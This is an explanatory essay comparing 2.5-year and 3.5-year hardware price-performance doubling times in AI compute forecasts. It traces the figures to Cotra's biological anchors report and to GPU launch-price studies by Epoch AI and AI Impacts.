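# Hardware efficiency doubling times of 2.5 and 3.5 years as a basis for projecting AI compute

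## What a hardware doubling time measures and how forecasts use it

Hardware efficiency, or price-performance, is the amount of computation that a dollar of computer hardware buys. It has grown roughly exponentially for decades, so writers usually describe its growth by a doubling time, the number of years until a dollar buys twice as much computation. Long-range forecasts of artificial intelligence depend on this figure because training a large AI model takes a great deal of computation, and estimating how much a developer could afford in 2040 or 2060 requires an assumption about its price. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, according to the essay series *Transformative AI and Compute*. A passage from her report, later quoted by Rose Hadshar, contrasts a doubling time of 2 to 2.5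 years with a slower one of about 3.5 years. After thirty years, a dollar would buy about eleven times as much computation with a 2.5-year doubling time as with a 3.5-year one.

### Operations, chips and two kinds of efficiency

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, while a chip's data sheet gives its speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The data sheet usually lists several speeds, because a chip performs more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits. Any comparison between an old chip and a new one therefore has to use the same number format for both.

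Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers designed them to draw images for video games, which is essentially done by multiplying matrices. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, the partial results of a matrix product do not depend on one another, so a chip with many small computing units can calculate them at the same time. Training a neural network is largely the same kind of arithmetic, so GPUs became the standard chips for AI. More specialised chips, such as Google's tensor processing units, trade some flexibility for more speed at this arithmetic.

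Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is weak evidence that operations per dollar double at the same rate, though people often use it that way. Designers can use extra transistors for memory or more processing cores, which may not make a given program faster. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that the speed of ordinary processors kept pace with the transistor count until about 2005 and then fell behind. Speed can also rise faster than the transistor count when a new design suits the work better. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) accordingly treats Moore's law as one driver of price-performance and specialised chip design as another. Operations per dollar can also improve without technical progress if the same chip gets cheaper.

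"Hardware efficiency" can mean compute per dollar or compute per unit of energy. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses it for FLOP per dollar and sets the price of compute equal to one divided by that number, so doubling efficiency halves the price. Many engineers use it for operations per joule, which is the same as FLOP/s per watt because a watt is one joule per second. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives separate growth rates for speed, operations per dollar and operations per watt.

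Operations per dollar and operations per joule can easily improve at different rates. If a new chip runs twice as fast as its predecessor on the same power but sells for twice the price, operations per joule double while operations per dollar of hardware stay the same. The doubling times of 2.5 and 3.5 years are for operations per dollar. Energy efficiency, measured in operations per joule, affects the full cost of running a chip through the electricity bill, but a measure that divides speed by purchase price leaves it out.

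### From dollars to training compute

Forecasts put hardware efficiency to work through an identity:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar

Pilz and colleagues formally define hardware efficiency as a function that converts dollars invested into a budget of operations. If spending stays the same and hardware efficiency doubles, training compute doubles.

Buyers pay for chips rather than for individual operations. Dividing a chip's speed by its price gives FLOP/s per dollar, and multiplying that by the time the chip is used gives FLOP per dollar. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the example of Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for AI training when the model appeared. The H100 costs about $30,000 and performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, which is about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for each year of use.

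That assumes a chip running at its peak speed, which no chip does. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives the usual correction, which calculates training compute by multiplying the training time by the number of chips, their peak FLOP/s and the utilisation rate (the share of peak speed that the training run achieves). It suggests 30% utilisation as a reasonable baseline. For example, five H100s running for two days supply ten GPU-days, which at 30% utilisation comes to about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

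The dollar side needs a convention too, because the chips are still there when the run ends. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) charges a run only for the share of the chips' working life that it uses up, so a run lasting a tenth of that life bears a tenth of the purchase price. When one divides the operations by this cost, the number of chips and the length of the run cancel out, which leaves

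operations per dollar = (peak FLOP/s ÷ chip price) × utilisation × working life in seconds

If an H100 runs at 35% utilisation for two years, as Epoch AI assumed, it yields about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. A training run with a hardware cost of $100 million would then use about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A hardware doubling time usually describes the bracketed term in that formula, the only part that comes from the chip market. Utilisation and working life, if constant, affect the level of the curve but not its growth rate. Assuming three years of service instead of two raises computation per dollar by 50% in every year and leaves the doubling time unchanged. For this reason, the Epoch AI study expresses more confidence in its growth rates than in its dollar figures. The reasoning fails if utilisation or working life changes over the years, because the operations a developer actually gets per dollar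 then grow at a different rate from the ratio on the data sheets.

Chip prices also leave out switches and cables, cooling, power supply and staff. Cloud rental prices cover more of these costs but include the vendor's profit, so Epoch AI regards them as an upper bound on the cost of training. FLOP/s, the numerator, measures only arithmetic speed, but a real training run also depends on memory and on the links between chips. In a newer series on the AI chips that companies buy, Epoch AI uses peak speeds from data sheets and warns that actual performance on a particular job can differ substantially.

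*GATE* notes that twice the money buys about twice the computation only when purchases are small. At the scale of the world economy, the cost per unit rises steeply with investment because the semiconductor supply chain cannot expand without friction. Total computation still equals spending divided by cost per unit, but the two are no longer independent. A forecaster who raises spending a hundredfold without adjusting the price curve implicitly assumes that chip factories can keep up with demand.

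### Adding and converting growth rates

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(training compute) = log(spending) + log(operations per dollar)

Growth rates therefore add when expressed in logarithmic units, such as doublings per year or orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Doubling times must be converted to rates, by taking their reciprocals, before they can be added. Suppose, for illustration, that spending doubles every year. Hardware efficiency that doubles every 2.5 years adds 0.4 doublings a year, for a total of 1.4, so training compute doubles every 8.6 months. If hardware efficiency doubles every 3.5 years instead, the total is about 1.29, and training compute doubles every 9.3 months. The hardware rate makes little difference to the total when spending grows that fast, but it alone determines the growth of training compute when spending is constant.

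Epoch AI showed that subtracting the growth rate of price-performance from the growth rate of training compute gives a good approximation of the growth in the dollar cost of training. Longer forecasts include more factors. Cotra's includes algorithmic progress, which reduces the number of operations needed for a given result. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of her forecast, also lists the length of training runs.

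Authors express the same growth rate in several ways, and a good deal of apparent disagreement disappears on conversion. For a doubling time of T years:

- The yearly growth factor is 2^(1/T), and the gain after n years is 2^(n/T).
- A factor of ten takes 3.32 × T years, because ten is 2 multiplied by itself 3.32 times.
- Growth in orders of magnitude per year is 0.301 ÷ T.
- The continuous growth rate g, for formulas of the form C(t) = C(0)e^(gt), is 0.693 ÷ T.

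The continuous rate g is easy to misread. A doubling time of 2.5 years means growth of 32% a year, but g is 0.277, and a reader who takes that for 27.7% a year will understate the trend. In a set of projections of training compute, Epoch AI used the continuous form for its simulations but stated its hardware assumptions as the number of years for the cost of computation to fall tenfold, which was 12 in its pessimistic case, 7 in its middle case and 4 in its optimistic case. Those figures convert to doubling times of 3.6, 2.1 and 1.2 years, so the 3.5-year assumption is close to the pessimistic case and the 2.5-year assumption is between the pessimistic and middle ones.

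The conversions for the two candidate rates are as follows.

| | Doubling every 2.5 years | Doubling every 3.5 years | Ratio of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in operations per dollar, per year | 32% | 22% | |
| Fall in the price of computation, per year | 24% | 18% | |
| Orders of magnitude per year | 0.120 | 0.086 | |
| Years per factor of ten | 8.3 | 11.6 | |
| Gain after 10 years | 16-fold | 7.2-fold | 2.2 |
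| Gain after 20 years | 256-fold | about 53-fold | 4.9 |
| Gain after 30 years | 4,096-fold | about 380-fold | 10.8 |

If one projection uses a 2.5-year doubling time and another uses 3.5 years, the ratio between them doubles every 8.75 years. After five years the ratio is about 1.5, and few AI forecasts are precise enough for that difference to matter. After thirty years it is more than 10.

Forecasters can also express this gap as a delay. If nothing else changes, a milestone that requires a fixed improvement in hardware efficiency takes 1.4 times as long to reach at the slower rate. A thousandfold improvement takes about 25 years with a 2.5-year doubling time and about 35 years with a 3.5-year doubling time. Growth in spending would bring the milestone sooner in both cases.

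The rate is also used outside forecasting, and its exact value can matter little over short periods. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) used it to write down the value of chips, on the reasoning that a chip loses value as newer ones offer more for the money. At the paper's rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (a doubling time of about 2.15 years), a chip bought a year before training starts is worth about 72% of what it cost. The figure would be 76% with a doubling time of 2.5 years and 82% with 3.5 years.

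### Three questions about a fixed rate

Whether a doubling time of 2.5 or 3.5 years is a sound basis for a projection depends on three questions: have researchers measured the rate correctly, will it persist, and is a single fixed rate the right kind of input? A forecaster can answer yes to any one and no to the others, though people tend to treat them as the same question.

Researchers usually estimate a hardware doubling time from past data with a log-linear fit. They plot the logarithm of operations per dollar against the date, fit a straight line, and calculate the doubling time from its slope. The result depends on the chips, number format, price source and years they choose. Doubling times of 2.5 and 3.5 years are also hard to distinguish in rough data, because their slopes differ by only 0.034 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 1.5 over five years. Epoch AI estimated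 that the price of a given piece of hardware typically fluctuated by about the same factor from 2019 on. A long series with many chips can average out this noise, but a short series with few chips may not be enough to distinguish the two rates.

Even a perfectly measured rate describes only the years it was measured over and does not show whether the trend will continue. Epoch AI labelled its extrapolation of 70 years of computing trends "projections, not predictions", meaning that it showed what would follow if past growth continued, not what to expect. One reason for the caution was that Moore's law was likely to break down in some important way within a few decades. Judging whether the trend will last requires knowing where the gains come from and how much more each source can contribute, which better data on past prices cannot establish.

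The form of the input gets the least attention. According to Hadshar's account of its inputs, Cotra's model uses a single halving time for the price of computation from 2025 to 2100. The model also has a ceiling, and according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, operations per dollar level off after six orders of magnitude of progress. Well below that ceiling, the halving time alone sets the pace. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* describes a curve whose effective doubling time shortens over time. No single T can describe such a curve, or a trend that slows down. Even someone who expects steady exponential growth may be unsure of its rate, and a single value of T leaves that uncertainty out of the forecast.

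## Where the 2.5-year and 3.5-year figures come from

The 2.5-year doubling time is a judgment Ajeya Cotra made in 2020, when she worked at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. She picked a rate between two historical trends, a fast one that had lasted for decades and a slower one from about 2008 to 2018. The 3.5-year figure describes the slower trend. Its origin as a forecast is less clear, although at least one critic of Cotra's report expected progress to continue at roughly that pace.

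Cotra chose her 2.5-year figure before the measurements of GPU prices that also came out near 2.5 years. Her figure was therefore not based on those measurements, though the agreement can make it look like an empirical result.

### Cotra's hardware forecast

Cotra's report estimates the probability that, by a given year, someone could afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI model. It is usually called "biological anchors" because she estimated how much computation that would take by comparison with the human brain, a human childhood and evolution since the first animals with neurons. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, operations per dollar, spending and algorithmic progress in her model all follow logistic curves, which grow exponentially at first and flatten as they approach a limit.

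The hardware curve takes three inputs:

- a starting level of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025
- a halving time of 2.5 years for the price of computation
- a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar

The ceiling is 2.5 million times the starting level, or about 21 doublings away. Steady growth at Cotra's rate would reach it in 53 years, in 2078. On a logistic curve, growth would slow gradually, but only late in the period. The effective doubling time is still only 2.8 years in 2070 and lengthens to 5 years by 2078. With a 3.5-year doubling time, the ceiling would be 74 years away and would hardly slow growth before the late 2080s.

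*Transformative AI and Compute* points out that the six orders of magnitude allowed by Cotra's ceiling are half of what the industry had achieved in the previous 60 years. Twelve orders of magnitude in 60 years is a doubling every 1.5 years. Cotra's rate was cautious by that standard, though it was faster than any rate seen in the preceding decade.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* reproduces the passage in which Cotra explained her choice. Moore's law, which she took to mean a doubling every one to two years, had described growth reasonably well until the mid-2000s. From about 2008 to 2018, effective operations per dollar had doubled only every three to four years. Other things being equal, she thought the recent decade more informative than older data, and she suspected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had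 continued through more than one change of underlying technology, and she saw little sense in extrapolating from ten slow years to a period several times as long. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, was a large improvement on its predecessor, the V100. She thought this might fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5.

These considerations don't determine a doubling time by themselves, but Cotra's figure of 2.5 years implies rough weights for the two trends. If the doubling time was 1.5 years under the old trend and 3.5 under the recent one, the rates are 0.67 and 0.29 doublings per year. Cotra's rate is 0.40, which puts about 70% of the weight on the slower, recent decade. Equal weights would have produced a doubling time of 2.1 years.

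*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* calls the argument from the older trend weak and the argument from the A100 particularly weak. The complaint about the A100 is justified, because one pair of chips cannot distinguish the two candidate rates. Cotra later wrote that the A100 delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100, and by her dating the two chips came out roughly two and a half years apart. A 2.5-fold gain over that time is a doubling every 1.9 years, but a typical price fluctuation, a factor of about 1.5, could turn that into a doubling every 3.4 years. The argument from the older trend is stronger, because a fifty-year forecast needs more than ten years of evidence. However, the older trend is useful only if the industry can repeat the kind of transition that kept it going.

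### The bottom-up check

Cotra also listed the improvements she could foresee in silicon chips. Lennart Heim summarises the list in *Transformative AI and Compute* as five factors that multiply to about 144 over roughly 20 years.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 | 1.6 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 | 2.6 |
| Development costs spread over longer product cycles | 2 | 1 |
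| Purchase price spread over a longer working life | 2 | 1 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and optimisation | 2 | 1 |
| Together | 144 | 7.2 |

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years. Cotra's headline rate of a doubling every 2.5 years would give a 256-fold gain over the same period, so the list falls short by a factor of 1.8. This discrepancy is small given that the 20 years are approximate, since the same 144-fold gain in 18 years would match the headline rate almost exactly.

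Traditional Moore's law progress contributes little. A threefold gain from transistors over 20 years is one doubling every 12.6 years, and the list depends much more on chip design and economics.

The factor of six for chip design has two parts, according to passages quoted in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar's comparison of Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Moving data accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU, and Cotra thought that designs with more localised memory could cut total costs about threefold. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could add another factor of two. She expected this sixfold gain within 5 to 10 years and described it as a one-time improvement.

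The threefold saving looks optimistic. If communication makes up 75% of the cost and falls until it equals the cost of arithmetic, the total halves. For the total to fall to a third, communication would have to cost about a third as much as arithmetic.

The three factors of two concern price more than speed. When chips improve slowly, a manufacturer can sell each design for longer and spread its development costs over more years, and competition should lead it to pass the saving on to buyers. Buyers can also use their chips for longer, because they become obsolete later. A stable design produced at large scale can be optimised more intensely, which reduces the cost of the chip relative to the electricity it consumes. Two of these savings depend on slow technical progress, so a forecaster cannot combine them with a rapid improvement in transistors.

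A measure of hardware efficiency based on launch prices would leave out the gain from a longer working life and show at most a 72-fold improvement, or a doubling every 3.2 years. Cotra's forecast could therefore be faster than a measured rate partly because the two define efficiency differently.

The list does not rule out 3.5 years either, because five round guesses are too imprecise to distinguish rates that differ by a factor of three over 20 years. Doubling every 3.5 years gives a 53-fold gain in that time. If transistors stopped improving, the remaining four factors would multiply to 48, a doubling every 3.6 years.

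With the sixfold gain, both rates could also be right over different periods. If chips improve at the 3.5-year rate throughout and specialisation for AI adds a single factor of six, the total gain over 20 years is about 315-fold, equivalent to a doubling every 2.4 years. Over 50 years, the equivalent doubling time lengthens to about 3 years because the one-time gain is spread over a longer period. A reader who replied to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* similarly suggested that computation for AI could outpace the general trend for perhaps ten years but not permanently. The calculation assumes that the 3.5-year trend contains no gains from specialisation. If it contains some, as it may well, the combined rate would be slower.

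Even at face value, the 144-fold gain covers only a little over two of the six orders of magnitude in the forecast. For the rest, Cotra relied on silicon improvements that nobody could yet list and on new kinds of hardware. She mentioned optical computing, which some companies were already developing, and more distant possibilities such as three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing. For these reasons, she bet that operations per dollar would eventually pass the plateau that the listed improvements implied.

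Cotra expressed little confidence in the result. She called the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the quantitative estimates in her report, meaning that a modest amount of further research could improve them. She knew that the semiconductor industry regularly produced detailed technical forecasts, but she had not read any of them or interviewed any hardware experts. As Hadshar also records, she considered the forecast most plausible up to about 2040, roughly when the list of foreseeable improvements runs out. Applying the 2.5-year rate in 2060 extends it well beyond the period in which Cotra had much confidence in it.

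### Tracing the 3.5-year figure

The clearest source for the 3.5-year figure is *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, which cites a finding by the research organisation Median Group that the price of computation had halved about every 3.5 years over the preceding decade. Cotra's range of three to four years for 2008 to 2018 has the same midpoint, and she used "~3.5 year" as shorthand for the slow trend when discussing the A100.

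If Cotra used a slower forecast anywhere, it would probably be in the conservative case of her sensitivity analysis. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* reports that in this case developers in 2100 still cannot afford anything close to the computation that evolution performed, but it gives no halving time. The template spreadsheet that Cotra published for readers to adjust is set to 2.5 years. Without a documented conservative setting of 3.5 years, a projection at that rate is best treated as an unattributed slow case. It extends the trend of 2008 to 2018 indefinitely, which Cotra declined to do.

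The same critique comes closest to defending that step. It argues that price-performance would probably keep improving at the recent pace, with the price of computation halving every three to four years, or slow further as chips approached physical limits. After a decade of slower progress, a sudden jump to a much faster pace seemed unlikely. The critique gives about a 20% chance that the trend would robustly speed up over the next 20 years and hold that pace for another 30, and so about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. On this view 3.5 years is a central or even optimistic value, so the critique's argument doesn't support using it as the pessimistic end of a range.

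The number 3.5 also appears in this literature for other quantities. *Transformative AI and Compute* cites a 2018 estimate by Ryan Carey that the rapid growth in AI training compute could last another 3.5 to 10 years before its cost reached the scale of a national megaproject. That range is the remaining life of a trend rather than a hardware doubling time. Cotra's model uses halving times of 2 to 3.5 years for algorithmic progress, with 3.5 years applying to the requirement she based on a human lifetime.

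Cotra's hardware forecast is built on a 2.5-year doubling time, but calculating a doubling time from its end points gives 3.5 years. The forecast has 21 doublings between 2025 and 2100, and they take longer than 2.5 years on average because growth has nearly stopped by the last two decades of the century. Hadshar also lists 2.5 years as Cotra's doubling time for a different quantity, spending on the most expensive training run.

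### The starting level and its revision

A projection needs a starting point as well as a rate, and Cotra's starting point turned out to be a long way off. In August 2022 she published *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, which brought forward her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Hadshar gives her revised hardware level for 2025 as 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, 9.5 times the original 4 × 10¹⁷. Cotra had three reasons for raising it:

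- She had used the V100 as her reference chip, and the A100 offered two to three times as much computation per dollar.
- She had used a public rental price of about $1 an hour, and large companies paid two to three times less.
- She had assumed that training runs achieved about a third of a chip's peak speed, and by 2022 the share was perhaps a half.

Multiplying the middle of each range, 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, gives 9.4, almost exactly the size of the revision. The low ends multiply to 6 and the high ends to 13.5. Only one of the three corrections, the change of chip, concerns better hardware, and it partly corrects the date of the estimate, since Cotra concluded that her V100-based figure fit 2018 or 2019 better than 2020. The other two concern what large developers paid and how well they used their chips.

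A 9.5-fold error equals about eight years of progress at a 2.5-year doubling time and more than eleven at 3.5 years. Two projections that started from the same level in 2025, one at each rate, would differ by a factor of only 3.3 by 2040 and would take 28 years to differ by a factor of 9.5. For a forecast of ten or twenty years, the starting level therefore deserves at least as much attention as the rate.

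The revised level may still have been too low. Hadshar notes that Epoch AI's estimate of the level already reached by 2023, 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, was about 10% higher than Cotra's new figure for 2025.

Such comparisons depend heavily on accounting conventions. On Epoch AI's assumptions, an H100 yields about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, less than a fifth of Cotra's revised level. If the buyer pays half as much, achieves 50% utilisation instead of 35% and keeps the chip for four years instead of two, the same H100 yields 4.2 × 10¹⁸. Anyone who estimated a growth rate from one author's early level and another author's later one could easily mistake this sixfold difference for progress. Over five years, it would look like a doubling every 1.9 years.

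### The same rate over a shorter horizon

In March 2021, Open Philanthropy published another forecast that needed an assumption about compute growth, but over a much shorter period. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the chance that researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He treated past research as a series of failed trials and estimated how likely one of the coming trials was to succeed. In one version, each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the compute used to develop the largest AI systems. The number of trials by the end of 2036 then depends on how fast that compute grows, which depends partly on how fast hardware gets cheaper.

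Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time gives an 84-fold gain in operations per dollar from 2020 to 2036, which rounds to two orders of magnitude. A gain of exactly two orders of magnitude would imply a doubling time of about 2.4 years. With a 3.5-year doubling time, the gain would be 24-fold, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. A forecast that assumes two orders of magnitude of hardware improvement over these 16 years therefore implies roughly Cotra's rate, even if it doesn't state a doubling time.

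The choice of doubling time matters less in Davidson's framework than the gap between 84-fold and 24-fold suggests, because he counts proportional increases. Those figures correspond to 6.4 and 4.6 doublings, and growth in spending adds further doublings to both. Other inputs had large effects on his answer. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15% when he counted increases in compute instead of calendar years. That compute-based estimate ranged from 2% to 22% depending on the assumed chance of success on the first trial, which he considered the most important input.

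## What studies of GPU launch prices found

In 2022, two years after Ajeya Cotra settled on a doubling time of 2.5 years, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 2.46 years in a sample of 470 GPUs. Asya Bergal had already measured a slower rate, equivalent to doubling about every 3.8 years, in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). Both studies divided each GPU's peak speed by its launch price, and much of the difference between their results comes from which GPUs they selected.

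These studies are now history, and later data give faster rates: a doubling every 1.7 years for the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, and about every two years for 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, as measured by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

### From price lists to a doubling time

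A launch-price study has five steps:

1. Collect GPUs with a published release date, peak speed and launch price.
2. Convert the prices into dollars of a single year with a consumer price index.
3. Divide each GPU's peak FLOP/s by its converted price.
4. Take the logarithm of the result, fit a straight line against the release date, and turn the slope into a doubling time.
5. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the GPUs collected, allowing repeats, and fit the line again. After many such draws, the middle 90% or 95% of the doubling times serves as an interval around the estimate.

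The method is still used, for example in *GPU computational performance per dollar*, a chart by Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) on Our World in Data. The second step, adjusting for inflation, makes progress look slightly faster because it lowers the prices of later chips relative to earlier ones. With inflation at 2% a year, a doubling time of 2.7 years in current dollars becomes 2.5 years in constant dollars.

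*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists the prices and 16-bit arithmetic speeds of three generations of Nvidia's DGX server, each with eight of the company's leading chips of the time.

| Server | Launch | Price in 2023 dollars | Peak FLOP/s | FLOP/s per dollar | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 (V100 chips) | about 2017 | $183,000 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁹ | 9.74 |
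| DGX A100 | about 2020 | $226,000 | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 10.34 |
| DGX H100 | about 2023 | $349,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10.66 |

Because the dates are evenly spaced, the slope of the fitted line is the total rise in the logarithm, 0.92, divided by six years, which gives 0.153 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 2.0 years. This figure depends on which servers are included when the data are resampled. A draw with only the first two servers gives a doubling time of 1.5 years, and a draw with only the last two gives 2.8 years.

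However, the listed speeds do not all measure the same thing. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second on ordinary matrices, so eight of them perform about 8 × 10¹⁵, half the speed in the table. The higher speed applies only when at least two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero and the chip can skip them. The A100's listed speed also assumes these zeros, but the V100 cannot skip zeros, so its listed speed is the ordinary one. With ordinary speeds for all three servers, price-performance roughly doubles from each generation to the next, and the doubling time is 2.9 years whichever servers one compares. This correction removes the slowdown that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw between the second and third generations.

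The corrected figure also lies outside the range of 1.5 to 2.8 years that resampling produced. Resampling only tests how much a result depends on which chips are in the sample, so it cannot detect a definition of speed that changes partway through the series or prices that are all wrong in the same direction.

### All 470 GPUs

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu merged two datasets, one of 223 GPUs from Median Group and one of 413 from a 2019 study by Sun and colleagues. They removed duplicates and versions of the same product with essentially identical specifications. They also dropped GPUs released before 2006, because those chips predate the features that let GPUs run general computations and most have no published theoretical peak speed. The remaining 470 GPUs, made by Nvidia, AMD and Intel, went on sale between 2006 and 2021.

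The main analysis uses FP32, a 32-bit number format that was then the standard for graphics and the only format with a long series of data. The study also repeats the calculation for three smaller groups.

| GPUs included | Number | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| Best FLOP/s per dollar in each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 |
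| Used for notable machine-learning models, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| All with a usable 16-bit speed, FP16 | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69 to 3.62 |

In the full sample, GPU speed doubled every 2.31 years, slightly faster than speed per dollar. The average launch price therefore rose by about 2% a year, and nearly all of the gain in speed per dollar came from faster GPUs at similar prices.

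Requiring a known launch price could have biased the sample, since many GPUs have a published speed but no known price. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu checked this by plotting the speeds of 1,848 GPUs, including those without a known price. GPUs with a known price tended to be faster than the rest, but their speeds grew at about the same rate. This suggests that the requirement did not greatly distort the trend in speed, but the missing prices could still have followed a different trend from the known ones.

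Hobbhahn and Besiroglu concluded that a doubling time of about 2.5 years described the previous 15 years accurately, and that one below two years or above three was implausible. The central estimate is well supported for FP32 at launch prices. The two- and three-year limits are less secure, because the narrow interval depends on treating each of the 470 GPUs as independent evidence. Manufacturers sell many cards based on the same chip design, and those cards share its strengths and weaknesses. Del Sozzo and colleagues list only eight designs that Nvidia introduced for its data-centre GPUs between 2006 and 2021.

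As a rough estimate, if there were only one average for each of those eight designs, and these averages typically missed the true line by a factor of 1.5, the 95% interval around a doubling time of 2.46 years would run from about 1.9 to 3.5 years. This interval is probably too wide, because AMD and Intel have their own designs, which add some independent evidence. Still, the true uncertainty is likely to be larger than the range of 2.24 to 2.72 years suggests.

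Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found no statistically significant difference between progress in FP16 and FP32, and used this as a reason to concentrate on FP32, where they had more data. But their interval for the FP16 doubling time, 1.69 to 3.62 years, includes values much shorter and much longer than the FP32 doubling time. With only 91 GPUs, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

### The best value on sale

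A buyer who wants the most computation for a given budget cares about the best GPU on the market, so the trend for the average GPU may be the wrong one to extrapolate. Price-performance in Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's second group, which contains the GPU with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, doubled every 2.95 years. The average GPU improved faster, so the gap between the two trend lines shrank by a factor of two over 15 years.

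Bergal also tracked the lowest available price per FLOP/s. She collected GPUs from Wikipedia's lists and from searches for popular models, converted their prices into 2019 dollars, and fitted an exponential trend to the minimums recorded every ten days. For FP32, the lowest launch price per FLOP/s fell by about 17% a year from late 2007 to the start of 2020, or by a factor of ten in roughly 12.5 years.

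She repeated the analysis with street prices, the prices at which shops and resellers sold GPUs. These came from 38,138 price records for 352 GPUs, mostly from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. She removed the cheapest 5% of offers in each period to avoid brief discounts on a handful of cards. Her results, converted from years per factor of ten, give the following doubling times.

| Type of operation | Launch prices | Street prices |
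|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 3.8 years | 5.1 years |
| FP16 | 2.4 years | 3.0 years |
| FP16 multiply-add in one step | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |

The bottom row covers only about five years and includes tensor cores, which are circuits built specifically for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks. Bergal suspected that 16-bit arithmetic was partly catching up as manufacturers devoted more of each chip to it, and that its rapid gains did not reflect more fundamental progress.

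Bergal preferred the FP32 estimate based on street prices, which she considered closer to what buyers paid. It was the slowest in the table, a factor of ten in about 17 years. Part of the difference from launch prices arises because GPUs get cheaper after release. AMD's Radeon HD 5850, for example, launched at $259 but sold for about $185 in March 2011, when the street-price series began. Computation was therefore already cheaper when the series began than launch prices implied, so its price had less room to fall. Demand from cryptocurrency miners raised prices from 2017, but ending the series in 2016 shortened the estimate only from 17 years to 16.

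A trend through the lowest prices depends on relatively few GPUs, because the minimum changes only when a better offer appears. In Bergal's launch-price data, no GPU released after 2017 beat that year's best FP32 value. She offered $20 to anyone who could find one that did, and nobody claimed it. But the series had also been flat between early 2009 and 2011 before it fell again, so a pause of two or three years is weak evidence that a trend has ended.

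Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred their own estimates because earlier studies had used smaller datasets and Bergal had followed only the best GPUs. Her fastest rate, for 16-bit multiply-add operations, was based on nine data points. Small samples tend to increase random error, but they don't by themselves make measured progress slower. Bergal's focus on the best GPUs better explains her slower FP32 rate, since Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also found slower progress among such GPUs.

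Their paper also overstates the disagreement. It lists Bergal's launch-price doubling times as 4.4 years for FP32, 3.0 for FP16 and 1.8 for 16-bit multiply-add. Bergal had reported that prices fell by 17%, 26% and 46% a year, and treating those percentages as yearly growth in computation per dollar gives the listed doubling times. But when a price falls by 17%, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.83 times as much, a gain of 20%. The correct doubling times are about 3.7, 2.3 and 1.1 years, which match the table above apart from rounding. Bergal's FP16 rate is therefore almost the same as the 2.30 years that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found. The two studies do disagree about FP32, where the best-value GPUs doubled in price-performance every 2.95 years in one study and every 3.7 or 3.8 in the other.

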